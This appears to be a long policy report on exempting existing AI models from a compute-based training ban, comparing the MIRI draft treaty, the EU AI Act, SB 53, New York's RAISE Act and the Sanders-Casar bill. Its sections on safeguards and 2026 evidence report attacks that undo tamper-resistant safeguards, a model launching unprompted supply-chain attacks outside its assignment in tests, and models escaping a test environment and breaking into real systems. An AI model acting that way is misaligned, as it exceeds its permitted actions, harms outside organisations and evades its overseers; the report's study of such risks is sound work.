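Here W is an original matrix of weights and W′ is the adapted version. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. B could have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A could have 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The owner would then train only 131,000 numbers. An owner who also stored the original weights at 4 bits each could fit GLM-4.5-Air on a single H100.

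LoRA reduces FLOP by only about a third, because every token still has to pass through the whole model. A rule that counts FLOP would treat a LoRA run much like a full one, while a rule based on cluster size could miss it. LoRA works well for narrow changes, but full training usually works better when a model must learn a lot of new material.

Falling chip prices would let more people afford a 16-chip cluster but would not make it faster, because the MIRI draft sets its threshold by computing capacity rather than price. If the price of computing capacity fell by 30% a year, the $500,000 cluster would cost about $120,000 after four years. Scher and colleagues ask states to make only a "reasonable effort" to monitor chip sales and notice when private buyers assemble larger clusters. That might not be enough if millions of people owned suitable chips.

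Better algorithms would make enforcement harder. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, a 16-chip cluster could do after two years what takes 144 chips at the start. Scher and colleagues warn that at that rate ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

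### Weights that resist modification

Some researchers are trying to make harmful fine-tuning fail even when an attacker has the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes a training method that repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that the attack does not restore the blocked ability. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) showed that small changes to the attack could defeat defences of this kind. Someone with a private copy of the model can keep trying new attacks, so a defence that holds against the attacks its designers tried may still be of little use.

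Removing dangerous material before pre-training has been harder to undo. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, but could still use dangerous information given in the prompt.

By the usual formula, that attack used about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which would take roughly 13 minutes on 16 H100s at MIRI's assumed speed. An attacker with the same chips could run for months. AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, but that several used together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

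These methods would do little to limit further training of exempt public models, because nobody can add them to copies people have already downloaded. They also block only particular kinds of harmful knowledge, whereas a training ban aims to stop general improvement. Weights that resisted every improvement would also prevent people from adapting the model for legitimate work. The methods might still be useful if a treaty let owners of exempt private models publish them after the cutoff date, since a government could require owners to protect the weights before release.

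### The case for open weights

Open weights let outsiders study a model directly. AISI relies on them for some of its safety research, and much of the public evidence about post-training comes from work like INTELLECT-3, which researchers could not have done through a company's paid service. If a ban ended large training runs, the models already published would be the only large ones that independent researchers could examine without an owner's permission.

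Open models also give users an alternative to a few suppliers. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hospital or public agency can run an open model without sending its data to the developer, and the developer cannot later change or withdraw that copy. If a ban withdrew open models but exempted private ones, countries without their own laboratories would depend on the companies, most of them American or Chinese, that already owned the strongest systems.

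Supporters also argue that open models help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

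Papadatos's objection is strongest against publishing more capable models. Attackers will keep their copies of already public models whatever the law requires, so withdrawing those models would mainly take them away from defenders who obey the law. That is a good reason to let people keep using published models, but it does not justify letting owners of exempt private models publish their weights after a ban begins.

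## How the EU AI Act and US laws treat older models and later changes to them

No law in the European Union or the United States bans training above a compute limit. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers of large models to take steps such as assessing risks, reporting serious incidents and publishing safety plans. Lawmakers had to decide how to treat models released before these requirements began, and how much additional training should make a model subject to them. Anyone drafting a treaty that exempted existing models would have to answer the same questions, and regulators and companies are already working with the lawmakers' answers.

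### An expiry date and a design test

Article 111 of the AI Act treats general-purpose models and high-risk systems differently. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of tasks. Their providers, the companies that develop them and put them on the market, have had duties since 2 August 2025. For models they put on the EU market before that date, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

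High-risk systems are AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and medical devices. The Act exempts older high-risk systems indefinitely unless their design changes significantly after the cutoff date. However, those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, did not change the deadline for general-purpose models but postponed the cutoff date for high-risk systems. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT. Lawmakers wanted to give companies more time because the technical standards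 were late, but they also exempted more systems. For example, a company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 will not have to meet the new high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the tool's design.

The Omnibus also clarifies that a system counts as old if a company lawfully put at least one unit of it on the market before the cutoff date. The company can then keep selling the same type and model after that date without new duties or certification. The exemption covers the design rather than individual copies, so it does not limit how many people use an old system. It also gives companies an incentive to launch systems before the cutoff.

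Both rules depend on when a system reached the market, not on when its training finished. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies still training a model on 2 August 2025 could discuss difficulties with the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, but they got no two-year extension. This settles how the EU treats partly trained models, a question the MIRI draft leaves open. Inspectors can easily check a launch date because customers see the launch. A ban would need another test for models that a company had not released.

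### What counts as a significant change

The AI Act's preamble treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", the Act's term for a change that requires a new assessment of a high-risk system. The test compares the changed system with what its provider declared in the first assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper from a series with support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, shows how hard this comparison can be.

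One of its examples is a retailer's tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer also uses the tool to judge promotions and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it only retrains the tool periodically on the latest twelve months of applications, the answer is less clear, because the results may shift for some groups of people. If the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one and the tool's accuracy changes greatly, whether that is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the vendor anticipated it in the first assessment. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly.

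CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no first assessment to compare with. The same is true of the old high-risk systems that Article 111 exempts, since companies launched them before the assessments were compulsory. A ban would have the same problem unless inspectors tested every exempt model at the cutoff date and kept a copy of its weights. They could then tell whether an owner had changed the weights, but they would have to test the new version to learn how much the change mattered.

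In another example, a hospital uses one system to predict surgical risk and passes its scores to other systems that advise on anaesthesia and monitor patients for deterioration. If the vendor recalibrates the first system under a plan it declared in advance, the other systems may perform worse even though they have not changed. A rule that only requires each system to be reviewed separately would not address this, just as a freeze on a model's weights does not cover improvements to the software around it.

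### When the original developer keeps training

The European Commission treats everything a provider makes from one large pre-training run, before or after launch, as the same general-purpose model. DeepSeek-R1 would therefore be the same model as DeepSeek-V3. The Commission chose this broad definition because companies distil, compress and merge models so often that it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

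This definition works well in a law that imposes duties. The provider of a very powerful model has to keep assessing its risks for as long as it develops the model, and must keep the documentation up to date. In an exemption, the same definition would instead let an owner train an exempt model for years without losing the exemption.

The EU AI Act's extension to August 2027 covers older models throughout their lifecycle, so a provider that launched a model in July 2025 and greatly improved it in 2026 appears to keep the later deadline. Providers also need not retrain these models or remove what the models learned from past data if doing so is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify such cases.

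### Adding up the training

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

Because the count is cumulative, a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its training. DeepSeek-V3 is at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so DeepSeek could add another 6.7 × 10^24 before reaching the threshold, whether in one run or a hundred. This avoids a gap in the MIRI draft, which would allow ten runs that are each just below the cap. But once a model has crossed the threshold, training it further brings no new class of duties. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is already in this position.

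As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Activity | Counts towards the 10^25 threshold? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including discarded answers | Yes |
| Training of weights that the provider merges or builds on | Yes |
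| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Failed experiments, and research that only taught people better methods | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
| Training a separate reward model | No |

DeepSeek's R1 was fine-tuned on samples totaling 4.3 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, so generating the samples took about 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (4.3 × 10^9), or 3 × 10^20 FLOP. If DeepSeek had kept only one answer in ten, generation would have taken 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about as much as the fine-tuning. The Commission would count all of the compute used for generation, provided the samples stayed private. But the model that generated most of the samples had already been through a round of reinforcement learning, which appears to fall under the exception for parent models.

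The exception matters more when the parent model belongs to another company, because the new model's count then excludes all the compute that company used for training. A developer could also exclude the compute used to generate the answers by publishing them. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because providers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. That is a fair practical reason, but a ban would have to close the gap this leaves.

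The guidelines require providers to monitor their compute over a model's entire lifecycle and notify the Commission if the total passes the threshold, which suggests that training after deployment counts. But the Act's preamble refers to compute used "prior to deployment", which might suggest that it does not. A treaty should state in its main text whether this training counts, because an exemption for existing models mostly concerns training after deployment.

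### One third of the original compute

Different rules apply when an outsider modifies a model. The European Commission considers the modifier to be the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is further training that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final version explicitly limits this threshold to outsiders. If the original provider does the further training, the result can still count as the same model even after using more than ten times the original training compute.

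The threshold is proportional because the Commission wanted to treat large and small models equally. Training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, as the usual formula shows. With N parameters, D original training tokens and d added ones, the modifier crosses the threshold when:

6Nd > (1/3) × 6ND

N cancels, leaving d > D/3. An outsider would need about 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold with either Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3, even though Llama took more than ten times as much compute to train. This is sensible for a rule about paperwork, because a fixed compute threshold would cover people who trained a large model on modest amounts of data and miss people who thoroughly retrained a small one.

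The result looks very different as a limit on further training.

| Original model | Original compute | One third | Compared with MIRI's cap of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 | One third of the cap |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 times the cap |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 | About 130 times |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^26 | About 1,700 times |

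A proportional cap limits later training to a fixed percentage of the compute originally used to train the model. The owner of a model like Grok 4 could add 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, while the owner of a small model could add 3.3 × 10^22, or 5,000 times less. The larger allowance is about 170 times the MIRI limit for a new model. Using all of it would take about 19 days on 100,000 H100 chips, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

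If outsiders do not know a model's original compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets a fallback threshold. For a model that poses systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If the model's undisclosed compute was 5 × 10^26 FLOP, this is 50 times lower than a third of the true amount. The fallback would be useful in a treaty, because a company that refused to disclose its original compute could not claim a large allowance.

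The guidelines do not settle what happens when several outsiders modify a model in turn. If each adds a third of the compute already used for the version it received, the total grows by a factor of 4/3 each time. Eight companies in a row could then bring a model to about ten times its original training compute, since (4/3)^8 ≈ 10, without any of them exceeding the threshold. If regulators measured each addition against the first model instead, the same eight companies would reach only 3.7 times the original. Either way, limiting the total would require someone to track compute across the whole lineage.

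### Criticism and the Commission's answers

The evidence from R1 is the strongest reason to doubt that a model changes significantly only when a modification uses at least a third of the original training compute. R1-Zero's large gain in mathematics took only about 0.3% of V3's pre-training compute, so an outsider who did the same to V3 would be about 100 times below the threshold. The threshold is only an indicative criterion, so the Commission could still decide that such a change was significant, but the modifier could not use the threshold to predict that decision.

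Lawyers have focused on uncertainty for business. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that companies have to judge case by case what counts as a significant change. A company may also struggle to find out how much compute went into the original model, which is why the fallback exists.

The Commission has defended the high threshold as deliberate. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses modify models rather than build them, and that those making small changes should not bear all the obligations. The Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold,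 but calls the rule forward-looking because it expects people to use more compute to modify models.

The Commission has already raised the compute level that indicates a general-purpose model. It chose 10^23 FLOP after consulting the public, because the smaller models behind its earlier figure had come from non-commercial researchers. It has also promised to review its guidelines when technology or experience requires it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

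The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects them to intensify. The one-third rule may therefore go untested for some time.

### California adds later training to one total

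California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. A company that trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then used another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would have a frontier model, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. As in the EU, splitting the reinforcement learning into smaller runs would not keep the model below the threshold.

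Once a model is above 10^26 operations, its developer's duties under SB 53 no longer depend on compute. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, so a model already in use before 2026 needs no report while it stays the same. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

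This is reasonable for a disclosure law, because the public can compare the companies' criteria and criticise weak ones. In a ban, it would let the owner of an exempt model decide when the exemption ended.

SB 53 also deals poorly with models that one company trains and another trains further. It applies to developers who have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and another downloads it and adds 2 × 10^25. The resulting model is above the threshold, but neither company appears to have used that much compute itself, so it is unclear whether either has any duties. A ban would need to count all the compute used across a model's lineage, whoever did the training.

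### SB 1047's separate threshold and New York's rule on distillation

California's legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, which set a threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model with its own safety duties. Below that level, the original developer would have remained responsible for the modified version. The threshold was fixed, unlike the EU's, which is a third of the original model's training compute. It equals 30% of the compute in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, but only 6% for one trained with 5 × 10^26, so for the largest models it would have been stricter than the EU's rule, though still 300 times MIRI's cap.

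Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later. But SB 53 imposes lighter duties and requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model.

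The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the compute for making it cost more than $5 million. This would have covered transfers of ability that the EU's count mostly misses, but only very expensive ones. At the price MIRI gives for training, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost around $2,000.

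Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The legal news service Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### "Material modification" in the federal proposals

Congress may replace some of these state rules. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They had not formally introduced it as of the next day, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the draft would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Those laws would probably include SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

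The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists "material modification" and "substantial modification" among the draft's defined terms but does not give the definitions. A later bill from Obernolte, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines both. Its text is dated 22 July 2026 and leaves the bill number blank. Neither proposal is law.

In the FRONTIER Act, a "material modification" is a significant change to a developer's safety framework, the document that explains how the company manages catastrophic risks. The developer would have 30 days to publish a justification for the change. The term does not cover retraining a model. The bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a company deploys a frontier model, if the change makes a new risk assessment necessary. Its examples include releasing the weights, adding a feature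 and letting customers fine-tune the model.

This definition would catch some changes that a count of FLOP misses. For example, a company that published an old model's weights would use no training compute but would greatly change what other people could do with the model. The definition fits badly with the bill's compute threshold. Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it also counts the compute for any "other substantial modification", and releasing weights or adding a feature may involve no training compute. If the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria for both kinds of modification, and could resolve the mismatch then.

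Within a year of the bill's enactment, a large developer would need a safety framework covering each of its frontier models, including those it had already trained. Officials could later raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation but could not lower it. That might suit a law meant to spare ordinary models from regulation as computing gets cheaper, but under a ban, officials would need the power to lower the threshold as training methods improve.

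## Proposals that would restrict or withdraw existing models

A treaty drafted in 2023 would ban existing models based on the computation used to train them. A bill that reached Congress in September 2026 could also take existing models out of use, but based on their capabilities. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 makes an existing model illegal because of its training computation.

### A treaty that bans possession and use

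*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, the figure MIRI later chose for new training runs. Article II of the draft treaty would require states to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above that threshold.

The draft has no cutoff date and no exemption for existing systems, so a company would break the law by running, selling or even keeping a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Miotti's abstract and his summary of the articles mention only a ban on development. A state that wanted to keep its models could cite them to argue that the ban on possession covers only systems built in breach of the treaty. Article II gives this argument little support because it makes no distinction by date.

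Every frontier model would have to be withdrawn, along with many whose weights are published. Anyone who had downloaded DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B would possess a banned system. Models trained with 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP would stay legal, but anyone developing or using one would have to show that they followed safety rules, such as outside audits and information security requirements. At the price MIRI gives for training, 10^21 FLOP costs about $1,000, so these rules would apply to many small businesses that run modest open models.

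The treaty would close most of the gaps that an exemption leaves. Nobody could lawfully build better software around a frozen frontier model or use one for research. Developers also could not avoid the threshold by splitting further training into several runs, because it applies to the total compute used to develop a system.

Owners could still use distillation to get around the treaty, which would take effect 60 days after the second country ratified it. Until then, they could train small models on the answers of a large one. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into a model with 7 billion parameters would take about nine hours on 16 H100 chips at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. If the small model's own training stayed below 10^24 FLOP, its owner could keep it after giving up the large one.

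Miotti expects the threshold to fall as better algorithms and prompting let people do more with less computation, and states would review it at least once a year. In the MIRI draft, a lower limit affects only later training runs, but under Miotti's treaty it would also outlaw models that people had trained and used legally. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, states would have to cut the threshold to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years to keep the same limit on capability, and owners would have to give up every model trained with more than that. Lowering the threshold would cover old models that had become more useful without retraining, but a hospital or business could not count on keeping the model it had built its work around.

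An owner could also argue that few of its operations count, because Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and developers do most current training with 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. The MIRI draft prevents this argument by converting everything to 16-bit equivalents.

Miotti's draft treaty also has no timetable for deleting weights and no method for checking that an owner has deleted them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which he took some of his principles, gave states ten years to destroy their stocks under inspection. Deleting weights is harder to verify than destroying chemical weapons, because inspectors who watch a company erase a file can't tell whether copies exist elsewhere.

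### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced a bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules in place. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

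The permanent ban depends on capability, so it could apply to a model regardless of its age or training compute. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which accompanied the announcement, defines superintelligence more broadly than most researchers do. Their press release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses a narrower definition.

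| Part of the definition | Summary, 3 September | Press release, 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | Matches or exceeds human performance | Exceeds human performance |
| Breadth | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains |
| Systems that could become superintelligent | Covered if someone can "easily" modify them | Not mentioned |
| Catastrophic ability | Enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Enough to destroy or disempower humanity |

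Whether a ban covers AI that matches human performance or only AI that exceeds it could determine whether models already in use are banned. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means human-level ability. Under the September 3 wording, a regulator would have good reason to examine Astra as a possible banned system because of that remark. Under the later wording, OpenAI could reply that Brockman was describing a model that matches human performance but does not exceed it.

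### Judging a model by what it could become

The test of whether someone can "easily" modify a system matters most for an exemption, because it addresses further training before it happens. A regulator would assess both the existing model and the models likely to be trained from it. Testing only DeepSeek's V3-Base, for example, would have missed most of the mathematical ability that the company added at modest cost by training it further to produce R1-Zero.

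It is hard to decide what counts as easy, because the summary sets no limit in FLOP, dollars or time. A large company could easily afford R1's training, but most individuals could not. A better harness raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score without any training. A regulator might reasonably call both R1's training and the harness change easy, or only the harness change.

The answer would also depend on what people knew at the time. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, it had not yet published its recipe for R1, so an outside tester could easily have underestimated V3. Once the recipe was public, the same weights became much easier to improve. Under this test, a model could become illegal because someone else published a better training method. That makes sense for safety, but an owner could not know in advance how long a model would stay legal. With an open-weight model, the method might be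 published after millions of people had copies.

The press release has no such test, but it is a short description for the public, and courts would apply the definition in the bill itself. Without the test, a company could keep a model that was one training run away from superintelligence and would break the ban only by carrying out that run.

### Precursors and the pause

The bill's ban on precursors could affect more existing models than its ban on superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. In the press release, Casar adds the ability to develop new AI in place of humans.

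How many existing models this list would cover depends on how broadly officials read it. Almost any capable chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, so a broad reading of "deceive" would cover most models on the market. A narrower reading might cover only models that mislead their operators without being asked to. The ban on AI that develops AI raises a similar question of degree, because Claude already leads some of Anthropic's research and development, though people still supervise it.

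The pause is a separate measure, and Casar told reporters that it would not stop all AI systems. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would not automatically ban every existing chatbot, and its restrictions on advanced AI apply to systems that meet certain technical requirements. Companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute those systems, and approval before deploying them.

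Running a finished model is not development in the ordinary sense, so people could probably keep using most existing models during the pause. Further training is harder to classify because the summary of 3 September defines neither "advanced AI" nor "development". An owner could describe a round of reinforcement learning as maintenance of a product already on sale, while the department could call it the development of a more capable one.

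Sanders's own explanation supports the department's position. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from his Senate office, he objects to letting companies "make these products even more advanced". That describes post-training that makes an existing model more capable. It might not describe training that only repairs a fault, although a single run can both repair faults and increase capability.

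### Removing capabilities and destroying systems

The new department would monitor frontier models throughout their lifecycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The summary's two examples of such capabilities are subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. According to Tom's Guide, the department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

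These powers would let officials respond to a dangerous model without deleting it. But removing one capability from a finished model is difficult. Attacking software takes largely the same skills as finding and repairing its faults, so training a model to lose the first ability could damage the second. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is easier, but the ability may remain in the weights, and a little fine-tuning can bring it back. Officials would have to test the model by trying hard to recover the ability, as well as with ordinary requests. They would also have to let the owner train the model during the pause, since removing a capability usually means changing the weights.

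Anthropic has tried limiting access instead. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block* reports that the company gave its Mythos model only to selected partners because the model could find and exploit faults in critical software. In June 2026 Anthropic released a different version, without access to those abilities, to the public. This approach keeps the useful parts of a model on the market, but it works only while the owner controls the weights.

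Certain people who recklessly break the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could forfeit intellectual property linked to a violation, and could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. These penalties would give the owner of a borderline model a strong reason to withdraw it before being ordered to, and vague definitions would make withdrawal more likely.

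Several current employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for confronting the risk but asked for "a more measured approach". Casar says that others, including people in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Their objection is especially strong for existing models, because if the United States withdrew its own, people elsewhere could still download Chinese models that are several months behind the best American ones.

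### What a withdrawal would cost

Governments can already stop people from using a private model without requiring anyone to delete it. In June 2026, US export controls halted access to two of Anthropic's models until 1 July. Officials did this without a compute threshold or a new AI law. Because the interruption was short and Anthropic could restore the service, it is better evidence that governments can suspend private models than that they could withdraw them permanently.

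Deleting a model would cost its owner more than suspending it. At MIRI's figure of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, training a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $500 million in computation. If the model is only suspended, its owner keeps the weights and can sell access again if the rules change. After deletion, the owner would have to pay for the training again, and could not lawfully do so while a ban was in force. Deletion would also be hard to reconcile with Miotti's plan, since he would let an international agency lift the threshold once it had compelling evidence that people could build advanced AI safely.

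Most of a model's value comes from its use, which both forms of withdrawal would stop. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. Investors were paying partly for future models, but the company's current income depends on customers using the ones it already has. Withdrawal would end that income at once, while a pause on development would leave it in place at least until competitors caught up.

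Under Miotti's threshold, customers would have to switch to models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's distilled model with 7 billion parameters, a fair guide to what is possible at that level, fell well short of R1 even in mathematics. Someone who uses AI to summarise letters might hardly notice the difference, but a software company that relies on agents for long programming tasks would probably lose most of what it pays for. The loss would also grow the longer governments waited, because more businesses would come to depend on models above the threshold.

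Withdrawal could still be justified despite these drawbacks if an existing model threatened a catastrophe, so they are a poor reason to exempt a model that testers have found to be dangerous. But they do weigh against withdrawing hundreds of models on the basis of training compute, which is a weak indicator of what each model can do.

### Whether existing models are safe enough to exempt

MIRI judged in 2025 that frontier models were not yet dangerous enough to withdraw. Scher and colleagues would want controls on inference as well if an existing model could cause a catastrophe through use alone or could substantially automate AI development. Evidence from 2026 is relevant to both conditions.

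On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework for classifying dangerous abilities. It had first treated a model as High, the level below, only seven months earlier. The rating is OpenAI's own and describes what Astra can do without its safeguards. The version sold to the public refuses advanced cyber requests.

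AISI tested a version of Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, without being asked, it completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they rely on) against targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did this in 6.3% of runs. The attacks were all simulated, so the results show what the model will attempt when it meets no real defender, but they are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed in the real world.

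The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is more mixed. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons. Attackers with money and expertise are a smaller group than the general public, but they are the most likely to succeed in making a weapon.

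Models have already caused some harm outside the laboratory. MeriTalk lists the incidents that Sanders's office cites in support of the bill. OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment during testing and compromised Hugging Face. Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, and a Meta model hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access. These incidents happened while people were running the models, so a ban on new training would not have prevented them. An exemption would cover these models if their training finished before the cutoff date.

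None of these cases was a catastrophe, and some involved systems with fewer safeguards than the public versions. The cases are consistent with MIRI's view that existing models fall well short of superintelligence. But the first condition is now much closer to being met than in 2025, at least for a model that someone runs without safeguards. The MIRI draft does not require the owner of an exempt model to keep its safeguards on or its weights private.

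The second condition may be even closer to being met. In 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WSOC-TV, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own index of the work Claude leads, because outsiders made the estimate and it concerns the pace of progress. However, it covers only one company, and well-specified tasks are the ones AI handles best. Whether a doubling counts as substantial automation depends on the definition, but it would be hard to argue that exempt models cannot help build better ones.

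The premise of the exemption therefore holds much better for older and weaker models than for the strongest ones of late 2026. A treaty that took effect after Astra and exempted all existing models would rely on a judgement MIRI made about different models.

### Amodei's case for testing instead of a pause

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of this evidence but calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (essay of 30 November 2026, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits and that companies can develop it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

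He proposes five rules for American legislation:

- Developers would assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would carry out compulsory tests.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors.
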